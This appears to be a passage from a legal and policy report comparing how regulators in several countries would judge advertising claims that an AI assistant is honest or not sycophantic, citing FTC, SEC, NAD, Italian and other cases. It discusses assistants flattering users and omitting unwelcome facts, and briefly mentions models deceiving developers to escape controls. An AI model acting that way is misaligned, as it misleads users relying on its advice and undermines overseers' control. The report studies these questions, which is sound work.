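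No American enforcer appears to have challenged an express claim that an AI assistant is not sycophantic. The closest precedent is the enforcement action over the hallucination rate that Pieces Technologies claimed. Prosecutors have had more urgent cases to bring, and few companies made such claims before Google launched Gemini 3. A case about flattery alone would also lack an obvious victim, since most people who received bad encouragement never found out that it was bad.

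### Rivals in court

The Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising, lets a company sue a competitor whose advertising misrepresents either company's product. Consumers cannot sue under it. The plaintiff must show that the advertisement contained a false or misleading statement of fact, that it deceived or could deceive a substantial share of its audience, that the statement mattered to buyers, and that it harmed the plaintiff's sales or reputation.

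In an early AI case, the Illinois law firm MillerKing sued DoNotPay in 2023 over its "robot lawyer" advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case because the firm had not shown the required injury, whether lost clients or any other concrete harm. The "leading rival" in the invented advertisement should be able to show injury more easily, especially if buyers can tell which company the phrase means.

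A rival has a harder case to make than the FTC, which can act against a claim because the advertiser has no evidence for it. The rival generally has to prove that the claim is false or misleading. Suppose an advertiser says its assistant is "half as sycophantic" as a rival's, and the rival tests both on 1,000 independent items. The advertiser's assistant flatters users in 105 answers and the rival's in 140. The advertiser's rate is 75 percent of the rival's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 59 to 95 percent, so the claim is false on that test. A civil plaintiff needs only to show that its case is more likely true than not, so even a somewhat smaller test might persuade a judge.

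A rival's burden is lighter if the advertiser says that tests prove its claim, because the rival can win by showing that they do not. In 1992 the Second Circuit upheld an injunction on this ground against Quaker State, which had advertised that tests proved its motor oil protected engines better at start-up. The tests showed that the oil flowed faster, but residual oil from earlier drives protected the engine until the new flow arrived. An AI company could make the same mistake by advertising that tests prove its assistant gives franker advice when they show only that it rarely changes its answers.

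The ambiguity of "sycophantic" helps an advertiser sued by a rival. Courts presume that an unambiguously false statement deceived people, but if a statement has several reasonable meanings, the rival usually needs a survey showing how buyers understood it. The FTC expects advertisers to have evidence for every reasonable meaning, so the conflict between the Pander Score and FIGS would cause more trouble for an advertiser facing the FTC than for one facing a competitor. In court, each company could present a respectable test that favored its own product.

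### The National Advertising Division

A quicker option is the National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body run by the nonprofit BBB National Programs. It hears challenges from competitors and also examines advertisements on its own initiative. The advertiser has to show it had a reasonable basis for its claim, so a rival can succeed without proving the claim false. NAD can recommend that a company change or drop an advertisement, but it cannot order the company to do so or award money. If a company refuses to take part or to follow the recommendation, NAD can refer the matter to the FTC.

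The National Advertising Division's (NAD) 2025 decision on Microsoft's Copilot is relevant to honesty claims. Microsoft had advertised that 67 to 75 percent of users said they were more productive after using the assistant for several weeks. NAD found that the study measured whether users felt more productive and did not support the claim that they actually were. It recommended that Microsoft drop or modify the claim. Microsoft disagreed with some of the reasoning but agreed to comply.

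The advertising claim that "eight in ten users find our assistant honest" would have the same weakness, and might be worse. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, so a high approval rating could be evidence of flattery.

NAD also reviewed Apple's "Available Now" claim for a set of AI features, some of which Apple had not released when the new iPhones went on sale. It recommended that Apple discontinue the claim or modify it to make clear which features were available. A company could face a similar challenge if it advertised the honesty of its newest model while most free users still got an older one.

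NAD offers an expedited process for simple disputes, with decisions in about 20 business days. It could suit a dispute over a claim like "now available to everyone". A dispute over two sycophancy tests would probably be too complex for that process and would take months on the ordinary track, and both products might change before the decision.

### Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission

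The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments, has brought several cases over exaggerated claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle. Delphia had told clients that it used their data to make its AI better at predicting successful companies, but the SEC found that it had not. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". SEC rules require investment advisers to have a reasonable basis for believing they can substantiate the facts in their advertising, much as the FTC requires of other sellers.

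In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed technology company, without imposing a fine. Presto had said that its voice system for drive-through restaurants eliminated the need for human order-taking, but the SEC found that most orders still needed human help. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when contractors were doing the work by hand.

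All of these cases concerned whether a company had or used the technology it described. It is easier to prove that people in a call center were taking orders than that a language model flatters users more often than its maker implied. An investor case about honesty would probably need internal documents contradicting the company's public statements.

Companies face stricter liability when they offer shares. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a material misstatement or omission in its registration statement, the document it files with the SEC before selling the shares. They generally do not have to show that the company intended to mislead them or that they relied on the statement. Their claims are therefore much easier to prove than the fraud claims that shareholders brought against Cigna and Goldman Sachs, though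 vague language may still be immaterial.

Writing "we believe our models are honest" gives a company only limited protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. But the company can still be liable if it omits facts about the basis for its opinion and the omission makes the statement misleading to a reasonable investor. If its own tests had found that its models frequently lie, it would have to consider disclosing those results.

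Risk warnings can also mislead investors. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, allowed shareholders to sue Facebook for describing misuse of users' data as a possibility when it had already happened. An AI company could face a similar claim if it warned investors that its models "may" become sycophantic after finding that they already were.

These rules are now relevant to the largest developers. By mid-June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially for share offerings, and Anthropic's shares began trading in November. Harvey notes that companies must tell investors about an investigation as large as the states' inquiry. A prospectus could therefore give buyers of AI products useful information about sycophancy that the advertising omits.

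But investors can recover only their own losses. If a company's shares stay above the offering price, people who bought in the offering have little to recover under section 11, even if the company's assistant badly harmed its users. A false claim that the assistant is honest might even raise the share price by attracting customers.

### What California's SB 53 leaves out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

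The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers dangers such as help with making weapons of mass destruction, but only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition would not cover flattery that led a million users to make slightly worse decisions, a falsely reported hallucination rate, a hidden advertising arrangement or an exaggerated claim of truthfulness.

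Elsewhere, SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents in which a model deceives them to escape their controls and thereby increases catastrophic risk. This requirement does not cover a model deceiving customers.

SB 53 also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Ordinary advertising law has no such general exemption. A developer could bring sycophancy closer to SB 53's scope by including tests for it in its safety framework. A false statement about following the framework might then break the law, so a cautious company has a reason to leave such tests out.

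### Remedies for a product that keeps changing

The remedies differ almost as much as what each party has to prove.

| Route | Effect on the claim | Money | Continuing duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | An order can stop it and require evidence for future claims | Usually no fine for a first offense, sometimes payments to customers | Records, and sometimes notice to customers |
| State attorney general | A court can prohibit it | Penalties, and often refunds | Warnings, disclosure or product changes, by order or settlement |
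| Rival under the Lanham Act | A court can prohibit it and sometimes require correction | The rival's losses or the advertiser's profits | Usually only to obey the prohibition |
| NAD | A recommendation to change or drop it | None | None, though NAD can check compliance |
| SEC | An order against further violations | Penalties, and sometimes repayment to investors | Sometimes new internal controls |
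| Investors | Little direct effect | Losses on their shares | Rare, mostly through settlements |
| SB 53 | Covers only certain safety statements | Up to $1 million per violation | Published frameworks and incident reports |

The size of a state penalty can depend heavily on how a court counts violations. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, so the maximum would be $500,000 if a court counted each of 50 advertisements and $10 billion if it counted each of a million users.

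Refunds are difficult to calculate because most subscribers got something useful. Suppose an assistant costs $20 a month and a well-designed survey finds that buyers would have paid $18 without the honesty claim. A refund of $2 a month would be reasonable, but free users would get nothing, even if they got worse advice.

A ban on the words "half as sycophantic" would do little by itself. The company could switch to "far more candid", or release a model that made the original claim true. The eight states have a related problem because they are asking courts to change how ChatGPT works while OpenAI keeps changing it. Penalties are better suited to what an old version did. To control future conduct, a court needs an order that remains relevant after the next update.

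The Workado order, which requires timely evidence, is a good starting point for an order about sycophancy. Such an order could also require the company to retest both products after a major update to either, put the test date in the advertisement, and withdraw the comparison if the new result no longer supports it. A duty to explain the metrics, like the five-year duty imposed on Pieces, would help buyers understand the result. Terms this detailed are most likely to come from a settlement, since a court might hesitate to supervise a company's testing program.

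When the FTC or a state finds that a claim was false, it should also seek to have the company notify the people who relied on it, as the FTC did with DoNotPay's subscribers. A correction on the company's website would miss most of them. The notice could appear inside the assistant and identify the dates and kinds of advice affected, so that people who had asked about leaving a job or stopping a medicine could get a second opinion.

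Record-keeping deserves more attention in these settlements. By the time a case reaches trial, the company may have retired the model it advertised, leaving outsiders unable to test it again. An order should therefore require the company to keep a working copy of each version it used to support a claim, along with the system prompt and settings customers had at the time.

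## How consumer law elsewhere handles claims that are hard to verify

Most American cases about AI products concern statements a company made. In 2025 Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, opened three cases over chatbot companies' failure to disclose that their products make things up, and it had closed all three by the end of April 2026. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* describes them as the first in which a European regulator obtained binding commitments on hallucination warnings.

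### Italy's cases against DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI

The companies were DeepSeek of China; Mistral of France, which runs the assistant Le Chat; and ScaleUp of Turkey, whose NOVA app gives access to models from several other companies. The AGCM alleged that none of them had told users clearly and promptly about the risk of hallucinations.

DeepSeek had a notice under its chat box, "Generated by AI, for reference only", but it appeared in English even when an Italian user typed in Italian. Mistral had a help page about hallucinations and mentioned errors in its terms of service. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Generative AI and "hallucinations"* (2026), the objection to Mistral was that users were unlikely to see this information while using the product. *Delibera n. 80/26/CONS* (2026), an opinion from Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, quotes the allegation that NOVA had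 no warning anywhere, even in its terms. NOVA was also inconsistent about which models a subscriber would get.

Italian consumer law covers practices that could distort a consumer's "commercial decision", and much of what these companies offered was free. The AGCM reasoned that choosing NOVA over a competitor is a commercial decision even when the user pays nothing. Without a warning, people would make that choice mistakenly believing they could fully rely on the answers, and might then make decisions about their health, finances or legal problems on the same basis. Under this reasoning, the law also protects the many people who use an assistant without paying.

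Consumer law also applies to companies that barely advertise. DeepSeek told Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, that it had run no promotional campaigns in Italy and had only posted news on its official social media accounts (AGCM, 2025).

DeepSeek argued that no AI company has found a way to eliminate hallucinations and that its users already had enough warning. Mistral argued that everyone knows AI systems hallucinate (AGCM, 2026). Mistral's argument would be awkward for a company that also advertised its assistant as truthful, because a buyer who knows that chatbots make mistakes could take the advertisement to mean that this one is an exception. The AGCM did not have to rule on either argument, because all three companies offered to change their products.

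DeepSeek agreed to a permanent notice in Italian under the chat box, telling users to always verify answers because they may be inaccurate. It put similar notices on the sign-up page and inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Mistral's notice says that Le Chat can make mistakes and tells users to check its answers, with a shorter version for phones. NOVA also added warnings, and agreed to explain that it only gives users access to other companies' chatbots and does not combine or process the chatbots' answers, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026).

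DeepSeek went further and promised to reduce hallucinations. It will filter low-quality material from its training data, then train its models on specialized questions and answers, and then give them access to current information, prioritizing authoritative sources. AGCM praised this as an experiment in self-correction, while accepting that current technology cannot eliminate hallucinations.

The decision gave DeepSeek 90 days to carry out its commitments, but set no starting rate, target or test for the reduction. A fall from 20 to 19 percent would arguably satisfy the commitment. DeepSeek could also lower some versions of the rate by having its models decline more questions, as the two invented systems with different denominators did. A commitment to reach a stated rate on a named test would have been much easier to enforce.

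The AGCM closed the cases without finding that anyone had broken the law. If a company breaches its commitments, the authority can reopen the case and impose a fine of up to about $11.6 million, according to The Next Web. The lawyers' network GALA notes that the DeepSeek decision imposes no obligations on other AI companies, though it indicates what the AGCM considers an effective warning.

Two Italian regulators, the AGCM and AGCOM, also disagreed about who should handle such cases. AGCOM, the communications regulator, argued that the chatbots were a kind of search engine and so fell under the EU's Digital Services Act, which it enforces in Italy. To rebut this, the AGCM typed "Hi, how are you?" into both Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. The AGCM concluded that a chatbot which answers from its training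 and relates to the user "empathetically" is more than a search engine. It added that consumer law would apply even if the chatbots were search engines, so companies may face both regulators over the same missing warning.

### Why a warning is not evidence of honesty

The Italian notices are true and useful to users, but they would be equally true of an assistant that is wrong once in a thousand answers and one that is wrong once in three. A buyer comparing DeepSeek with Le Chat cannot use them to tell which is more accurate.

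Notices that appear below every answer also don't help a user pick out the wrong ones. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and puts the same notice below all of them. An answer with the notice has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the same as it had without the notice. DeepSeek sensibly adds an extra notice to medical and legal answers, which could do more harm, but that notice depends on the subject, not on how likely the particular answer is to be wrong.

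The notices are also about accuracy, and an honesty claim usually covers more than that. Someone who asks an assistant whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant can follow the notice, check the figures in the reply and find them all correct, but the reply may still be flattering because of what the assistant left out.

A company could therefore show the Italian notice to every user and still have no support for the claim "Our assistant tells you the truth, not what you want to hear." If anything, the notice contradicts the first half of that claim. The AGCM's cases set a reasonable minimum for companies that make no special promise about their assistant. Once a company makes such a promise, the law requires evidence, and countries differ on who must produce it and when.

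### The European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), the EU law behind the Italian cases, bans misleading claims and omissions in dealings with consumers. It allows obvious exaggeration, much as American law allows puffery.

Article 12 of the directive requires member states to give their courts or regulators the power to demand that a company prove a factual claim, when this seems appropriate in the circumstances. If the company provides no evidence, or too little, the court or regulator may treat the claim as inaccurate. A regulator can therefore act against a claim such as "half as sycophantic" without running its own sycophancy test, but the article does not require it to demand proof in every case.

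Unlike American law, Article 12 does not require the evidence to exist before the advertisement appears. A company could first test its claim months afterwards, show a European court the results, and argue that the claim was accurate from the start.

Europe is stricter about comparisons with a competitor. A separate directive on comparative advertising allows them only if they objectively compare features that are relevant, representative and verifiable. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted "verifiable" in a 2006 dispute between the supermarket chains Lidl and Colruyt over advertisements comparing price levels. It ruled that an advertisement that omits the details of its comparison must tell readers where and how they can readily examine them, so that they can check the comparison's accuracy or have someone with the necessary skill do so.

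Under that rule, a company that called its assistant "half as sycophantic as its leading rival" would have to let others check the comparison, at least if readers could tell which rival it meant. This conflicts with the need to keep test questions secret. The company could probably meet both needs by publishing the scoring rules, the results and a set of retired questions with both assistants' answers, while an independent tester kept the questions for the next round.

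### The United Kingdom

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), Britain's self-regulatory body for advertising, applies a code that the industry writes. Companies must hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they submit an advertisement for publication, and the ASA may treat a claim as misleading if the evidence is inadequate. This requirement is close to the American rule. The ASA cannot fine anyone, but it can have an advertisement withdrawn and refer persistent offenders to public authorities.

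In February 2020 the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) ruled against Ryanair for advertising itself as Europe's lowest-emissions airline. Part of Ryanair's evidence was a 2011 ranking of airlines, which the ASA considered of little value for a comparison made in 2019. Some well-known airlines were missing from the ranking, so nobody could tell whether they had been measured. The advertisements also did not explain that the claim was based on emissions per passenger, which depend partly on how many seats an airline fits into each plane.

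An AI company could make the same mistakes if it advertised "the least sycophantic assistant" after testing last year's models, leaving out two strong competitors and not disclosing an unusual way of counting. Eight years is a long time even for aircraft, and a ranking of AI products can be out of date within two months.

Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a government body, has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it without first going to court. The maximum fine is £300,000 or 10 percent of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ASA can therefore rule quickly on the evidence and the CMA can impose a serious penalty, though a company that drops the claim after the ASA's ruling may never be fined.

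### Canada

Canada's Competition Act forbids claims about a product's performance that are not based on an "adequate and proper" test. Whoever makes the claim must prove that such a test was done before the claim was made. How rigorous the test must be depends on the claim, but a result that could easily be due to chance is unlikely to be enough.

The requirement to test a claim before advertising it applies even when the claim is not false or misleading. In 2010 the telecom company Rogers advertised that its discount brand, Chatr, had fewer dropped calls than new wireless carriers. The Competition Bureau sued, and in 2013 an Ontario court found that the claim was not false or misleading, but that Rogers had not adequately tested its network against some of those rivals in certain cities before it began advertising there. The court ordered Rogers to pay C$500,000 in 2014.

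Dropped calls are a good comparison for flattery because no single customer can tell whether a rival would have done better. Under the Chatr ruling, an AI company that claimed its assistant was half as sycophantic as a competitor's would be liable if it hadn't tested the claim beforehand, even if the claim was true.

The nearest Canadian ruling concerns a chatbot's answers. In 2024 a British Columbia small-claims tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its website chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision does not bind anyone else, but it supports Florida's approach of treating a chatbot's answers as the company's own statements.

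### Australia

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) can send a company a substantiation notice, which gives it 21 days to hand over information or documents that could support its claim. The company can be penalized for failing to respond. The burden of proof stays with the ACCC, which must still persuade a court that the claim was misleading, even if the documents are weak.

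Claims about the future are an exception. A company that says its next model will flatter users less must point to evidence that it had reasonable grounds for saying so, or the law treats the statement as misleading. DeepSeek's promise to reduce hallucinations would be easier to challenge under this rule if DeepSeek advertised it to Australians and had no evidence that its plan would work.

In the most useful Australian case, the hotel-comparison site Trivago advertised that it would help people find the cheapest rate for a hotel. In January 2020 the Federal Court found that Trivago's algorithm gave significant weight to how much booking sites paid the company per click. In about two thirds of listings, the most prominent offer was not the cheapest. Trivago lost an appeal and in 2022 was ordered to pay A$44.7 million.

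In the ACCC's case against Trivago, experts for both sides examined how the algorithm worked, and the ACCC could use Trivago's own data to count how often a cheaper offer was available than the one ranked first. A similar case about an AI assistant's independence would be harder to prove because there is no objective standard for the "best" hotel for a particular user, as there was for the cheapest. The ACCC would probably need an experiment with randomly assigned sponsors, or internal records of what the company rewarded in training.

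### Japan and South Korea

Japan gives companies the least time to support their claims. When the Consumer Affairs Agency suspects that an advertisement exaggerates a product's quality, it can demand supporting material, normally within 15 days. If the company doesn't supply the material, or the material doesn't show reasonable grounds for the claim, the law treats the advertisement as misleading and the agency can order the company to stop. The company may also have to pay 3 percent of its sales of the product. For that payment, the law only presumes that the claim was misleading, so the company can still try to prove otherwise. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that treating unsupported advertisements as misleading is constitutional.

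The agency asks whether a test, a survey or accepted expert opinion supports the claim, and whether what that evidence shows matches what was advertised. Taiko Pharmaceutical failed on the second point with its Cleverin products, which released chlorine dioxide and were advertised as removing viruses and bacteria from the air in a room. Taiko submitted laboratory tests done in enclosed spaces, but the agency did not accept them as evidence for ordinary rooms, where people open doors and air circulates. In April 2023 the agency ordered Taiko to pay about ¥607 million, a record at the time.

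For an AI assistant, a tidy multiple-choice test is a similar kind of enclosed space.

South Korean advertisers must also be able to substantiate factual claims, and have 15 days to respond when the Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) asks for the evidence. In 2023 the KFTC fined the country's three mobile carriers a total of 33.6 billion won for exaggerating the speed of their 5G networks. They had advertised a theoretical maximum of 20 gigabits per second, about 25 times the average speed customers got. Each had also claimed to be faster than the other two. At most one could have been right on any single measure, but a carrier can usually find a place or method of measurement that favors its own network. OpenAI and xAI could similarly each cite whichever of the Pander Score and FIGS favors its own model.

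Korea has also acted against exaggerated claims about AI. In 2025 the KFTC and the Korea Consumer Agency searched online shops and identified 20 suspect listings, many for household appliances whose "AI" was little more than a sensor that adjusted a setting. The sellers corrected or removed the listings. These claims were easy to check, because an engineer can establish how a fan controls its speed. The search shows that a regulator can find misleading AI claims without waiting for a complaint, but it offers little guidance on how to judge an assistant's character.

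### Checking green claims before publication

In all of these countries, regulators generally examine a claim after the public has seen it. The EU tried to go further with environmental claims. As with honesty claims, buyers care about them, can't check them in the shop, and disagree about what words such as "green" mean.

The EEB's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, a statement from a federation of environmental groups, cites figures showing that three quarters of products on the EU market carry a green claim and that over half of the claims are vague, misleading or unfounded. Almost half of the EU's 230 environmental labels had weak verification or none.

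The EU planned two laws on environmental claims. The first, adopted in 2024, has applied since 27 September 2026. It bans generic claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can demonstrate recognized excellent environmental performance. It also bans companies from inventing their own sustainability labels, which must now come from a public authority or be based on a certification scheme with independent checks. Companies that make promises about future environmental performance must publish a detailed plan and have an independent expert review it regularly.

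Germany's highest civil court had already taken a similar approach in June 2024, when it ruled against the sweet maker Katjes for advertising its production as "climate neutral". The phrase could mean that Katjes had cut its own emissions or that it had paid for reductions elsewhere. The court held that Katjes had to explain which in the advertisement itself, not just on a web page.

These environmental rules don't cover honesty, but they would be fairly easy to adapt. The adapted rules would ban "honest AI" as a bare slogan but allow "In our March test, it rarely abandoned a correct answer under pressure" if the company had evidence. They would also bar a company from awarding itself an "honest AI" seal. A promise like DeepSeek's would need milestones and an outside reviewer. The exception for excellent performance would be difficult to copy because the EU has no official standard for candor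 like the environmental ones that products can meet. Until it had one, the ban on the slogan would have no exception.

The second law, the Green Claims Directive, which the Commission proposed in March 2023, was supposed to set rules for how companies prove specific claims. Companies would have needed an accredited outside body to verify a claim before they used it in marketing, according to Personal Care Insights' *EU Green Claims Directive withdrawal threat sparks political backlash and NGO warnings*.

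Parliament and the member states each adopted a negotiating position on the green claims proposal in 2024. On 18 June 2025 the European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, objected that checking claims before publication would cost too much and make companies less competitive. Two days later the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and the final round of talks, due on 23 June, did not take place, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*. The Commission also objected to extending the rules to around 30 million very small businesses, according to Packaging Gateway.

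The green claims proposal then remained unfinished for more than a year. In its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, the European Commission proposed withdrawing bills that lacked support in Parliament and among member states. Bonini (2026) counted 18 of them in *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027*. Austria's chamber of commerce, WKÖ (2026), welcomed the definitive withdrawal of the green claims proposal because it spared companies extra cost and bureaucracy.

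Companies therefore face a ban on unfounded claims without a clear way to show that a claim is well founded, as Gros (2026) pointed out in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* before the ban took effect. The ban, which is the half of the plan that survived, costs companies less than advance verification would. A company can comply with a ban on vague words by deleting them, but a verification requirement makes everyone who makes a specific claim pay, including those whose claims are true.

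Advance checks would suit AI assistants even less than they suit products such as shampoo. Parliament wanted verifiers of green claims to decide within 30 days. At GPT-4o's pace of five major updates in about a year, a company might spend 150 days of the year waiting for approval of claims about its current product. One argument for trying advance checks is that only a few dozen companies develop leading models. But thousands more build products on those models, and a law that covered them all would face the objection that defeated the green claims proposal.

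Checking afterward is slow. In November 2023 the consumer federation BEUC complained about recyclability claims on bottled water. Coca-Cola and Nestlé agreed to make changes, and Danone was the last of the three to agree, according to BEUC's *Danone, Nestlé and Coca-Cola commit to address greenwashing*. The process took more than two years. Such a delay matters more for AI than for plastic bottles, because an AI company would have replaced the advertised model several times by then.

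A middle course would let companies publish claims without permission but require them to file the test, its date and the raw results with a regulator the same day. This would add little work for honest companies, since they should have the evidence anyway, and the regulator would already have that evidence if it opened an inquiry. However, people could still see a false claim before the regulator caught it.

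The Commission has since proposed a Digital Fairness Act and revised rules for cooperation between national consumer authorities. Retail associations responded by asking lawmakers to focus on enforcement and avoid new burdens for companies that already comply, according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Any proposal to check AI claims in advance would face the same request.

### Declared accuracy under the EU AI Act

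Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve a level of accuracy appropriate to their purpose, though the Act sets no general minimum level. The instructions supplied with a system must state its level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

Most conversations with an AI assistant fall outside the legal category of "high-risk" AI. The category covers systems intended for listed uses, such as selecting job applicants, judging creditworthiness or grading students, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

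If the company in the invented advertisement sold its assistant to employers for ranking applicants, Article 15 would require it to declare how accurately the assistant ranks them. The article would not apply if the company sold the same model to the public as a source of frank advice. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including giving information about capabilities and limitations to businesses that build on their models. Companies must also make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, but people can't tell from that disclosure whether the system flatters them.

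Even where Article 15 applies, it concerns accuracy, and a hiring system with a respectable declared accuracy figure could still agree too readily with a manager who had already chosen a favorite. That would matter a good deal to the other applicants, and a regulator could reasonably ask for a test that varies the manager's stated preference while keeping the applications the same. The declared figure would still be useful in an advertising dispute, because a company that declared 85 percent accuracy in its instructions would have trouble defending a claim of 98 percent on its website.

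### The rules side by side

The formal differences in timing matter less in practice than they seem to. In the audit described earlier, three raters each needed about 67 hours to check 1,000 verdicts, which is more than eight working days before anyone analyzes the results. A company that received a Japanese or Korean request could just about finish that work in 15 days if the questions, accounts and raters were already in place. Otherwise, it would need to have done the test before the request arrived.

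A company that wants to run one advertisement everywhere should therefore meet the strictest rule on each point. It should test the claim before publishing it, as the United States, Britain and Canada require, provide details that readers can inspect, as the EU requires, and keep a file that it can send within 15 days.

| Jurisdiction | Burden of proof | When evidence is needed | Standard | Main sanction | Nearest AI precedent |
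|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The FTC must show that the advertiser lacked a reasonable basis | Before the claim | Depends on the claim, the possible harm and what experts expect | Orders; usually no fine for a first offense | Workado's AI detector and Pieces' hallucination rate, both settled |
| European Union | Authorities can make the company prove a factual claim | When an authority or court asks; comparisons must be open to checking | Enough to satisfy the authority or court | Orders and national fines | DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI, closed with commitments |
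| United Kingdom | The advertiser, before the ASA | Before publication | Adequate documentary evidence | Withdrawal by the ASA; CMA fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover | None on honesty; Ryanair's emissions ranking is comparable |
| Canada | The company must prove that it tested | Before the claim | An "adequate and proper" test | Orders and financial penalties | Air Canada's chatbot; Chatr is closer on testing |
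| Australia | The ACCC, except for claims about the future | Within 21 days of a notice | Material that could support the claim | Court penalties, which can exceed A$50 million | Trivago's ranking algorithm |
| Japan | The company, once the agency asks | Normally within 15 days | Objective support that matches the claim | Orders, and 3% of the product's sales | None on honesty; Cleverin's virus claims are comparable |
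| South Korea | The company, once the KFTC asks | Within 15 days | Objective evidence for factual claims | Orders and fines based on sales | 20 listings for "AI" products, corrected voluntarily |
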